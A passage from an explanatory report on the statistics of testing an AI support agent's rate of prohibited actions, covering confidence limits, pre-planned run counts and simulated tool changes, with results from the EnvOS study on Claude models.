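The company should decide how it will interpret each possible result before it sees any results. For the new ticket tool, it might draw 300 fresh requests and run both versions on each. If the new version takes no prohibited actions, the company can renew the 1 per cent limit with a new date and the new tool's hash.

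One prohibited action in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 per cent. The company could add more runs, but it has to plan for this from the start. A plan that allows one prohibited action needs 473 runs to support a 1 per cent limit. If the company instead runs 300, sees one prohibited action and then adds 173 runs without another, the chance of wrongly passing an agent with a true rate of 1 per cent rises from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

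A comparison that finds no significant difference isn't enough to show that the original conclusion still holds. Suppose the old version has no failures in 300 runs and the new one has three. Chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish that the new version is worse. But the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is about 2.6 per cent, so the results no longer support the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent.

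The company can then narrow its conclusion. It might accept the higher limit, or claim 1 per cent only for an agent whose ticket links a person must approve. That restricted agent needs its own test results, which the company will already have if it prepared restricted versions in advance. If the failures are serious and no restriction prevents them, the company has to withdraw the conclusion and stop using the tool.

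After the engineers fix the cause, the company should check that the failed requests now succeed. It should then draw 300 new requests to establish the limit, because the engineers will have tuned the fix to the requests that failed.

### Testing changes before they happen

Some changes are predictable enough to test before a supplier makes them. When the company first evaluates the support agent, it could also run the agent with a customer search that returns the nearest match, a repository tool that creates public repositories by default, and a ticket tool whose description recommends linking tickets. It could base further tests on the 11 kinds of change in MCPEvol-Bench.

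Such a test is useful only if the change happens as intended and the grader handles it correctly. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, developed a way to check this before any agent runs. Their software makes a change in the middle of a task, such as moving an appointment after the agent has read its location. It then checks five things:

1. The right record changes once, at the right moment, and nothing else does.
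2. The agent can see only what the test intends it to see.
3. A scripted solution can still complete the task.
4. A deliberately poor script fails.
5. The grader accepts valid records and rejects corrupted ones.

The researchers also fixed their rules in advance and stored hashes of the test files, and the software would not run if any of those files had changed.

In one test, an agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, in 2 when the booking page reminded it to check and provided a link, and in 15 when the page showed the new location. In another test, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 checked the policy again without help and succeeded in all 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 without help and in 9 when the page showed the current policy.

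The same model handled one change but missed a similar one, perhaps because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. A company can't assume that an agent which handles a changed customer record will also handle a changed ticket. The clinic result also suggests having the scaffold fetch the customer's record again and show it to the model before the support agent sends a reply. This may work better than an instruction to double-check. These were small tests in a simulated workplace, with one run per condition, and they changed data rather than the tools themselves.

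Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading process on deliberately corrupted records. In a set of 26 based only on the written rules, it counted none as clean. In a set of 39 produced by another AI agent, it caught 25 but counted 12 as clean, although the researchers dispute some of the expected answers. During development, they found 11 defects, 7 of which had already affected runs with a recorded verdict. A company that builds its own simulated changes should expect some of its early results to be wrong.

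If the company tests variations of the tools in advance, its safety conclusion can cover each tested variation as well as the tools that were running in March. The number of runs needed depends on how precise the claim has to be. If the company divides 300 clean runs equally among five variations, the 1 per cent limit applies to the average across all five. Each variation gets only 60 runs, so its individual limit is 5 per cent. A 1 per cent limit for each would take 1,500 runs in total.

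When a supplier later announces one of these changes, the company can act faster. For example, if the database service adopts nearest-match search, the company can probe the new handler and compare its answers with the simulated version's. If they match closely, the earlier results are good reason to keep the agent running during a smaller live test.

The wider conclusion is still limited because the company tested variations it could imagine, not a random sample of future updates. Passing those tests doesn't put an upper limit on the effect of a different kind of update. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with five changes that may or may not happen producing 32 possible configurations. The results also depend on the model, so the company would have to test the variations again for a new snapshot.
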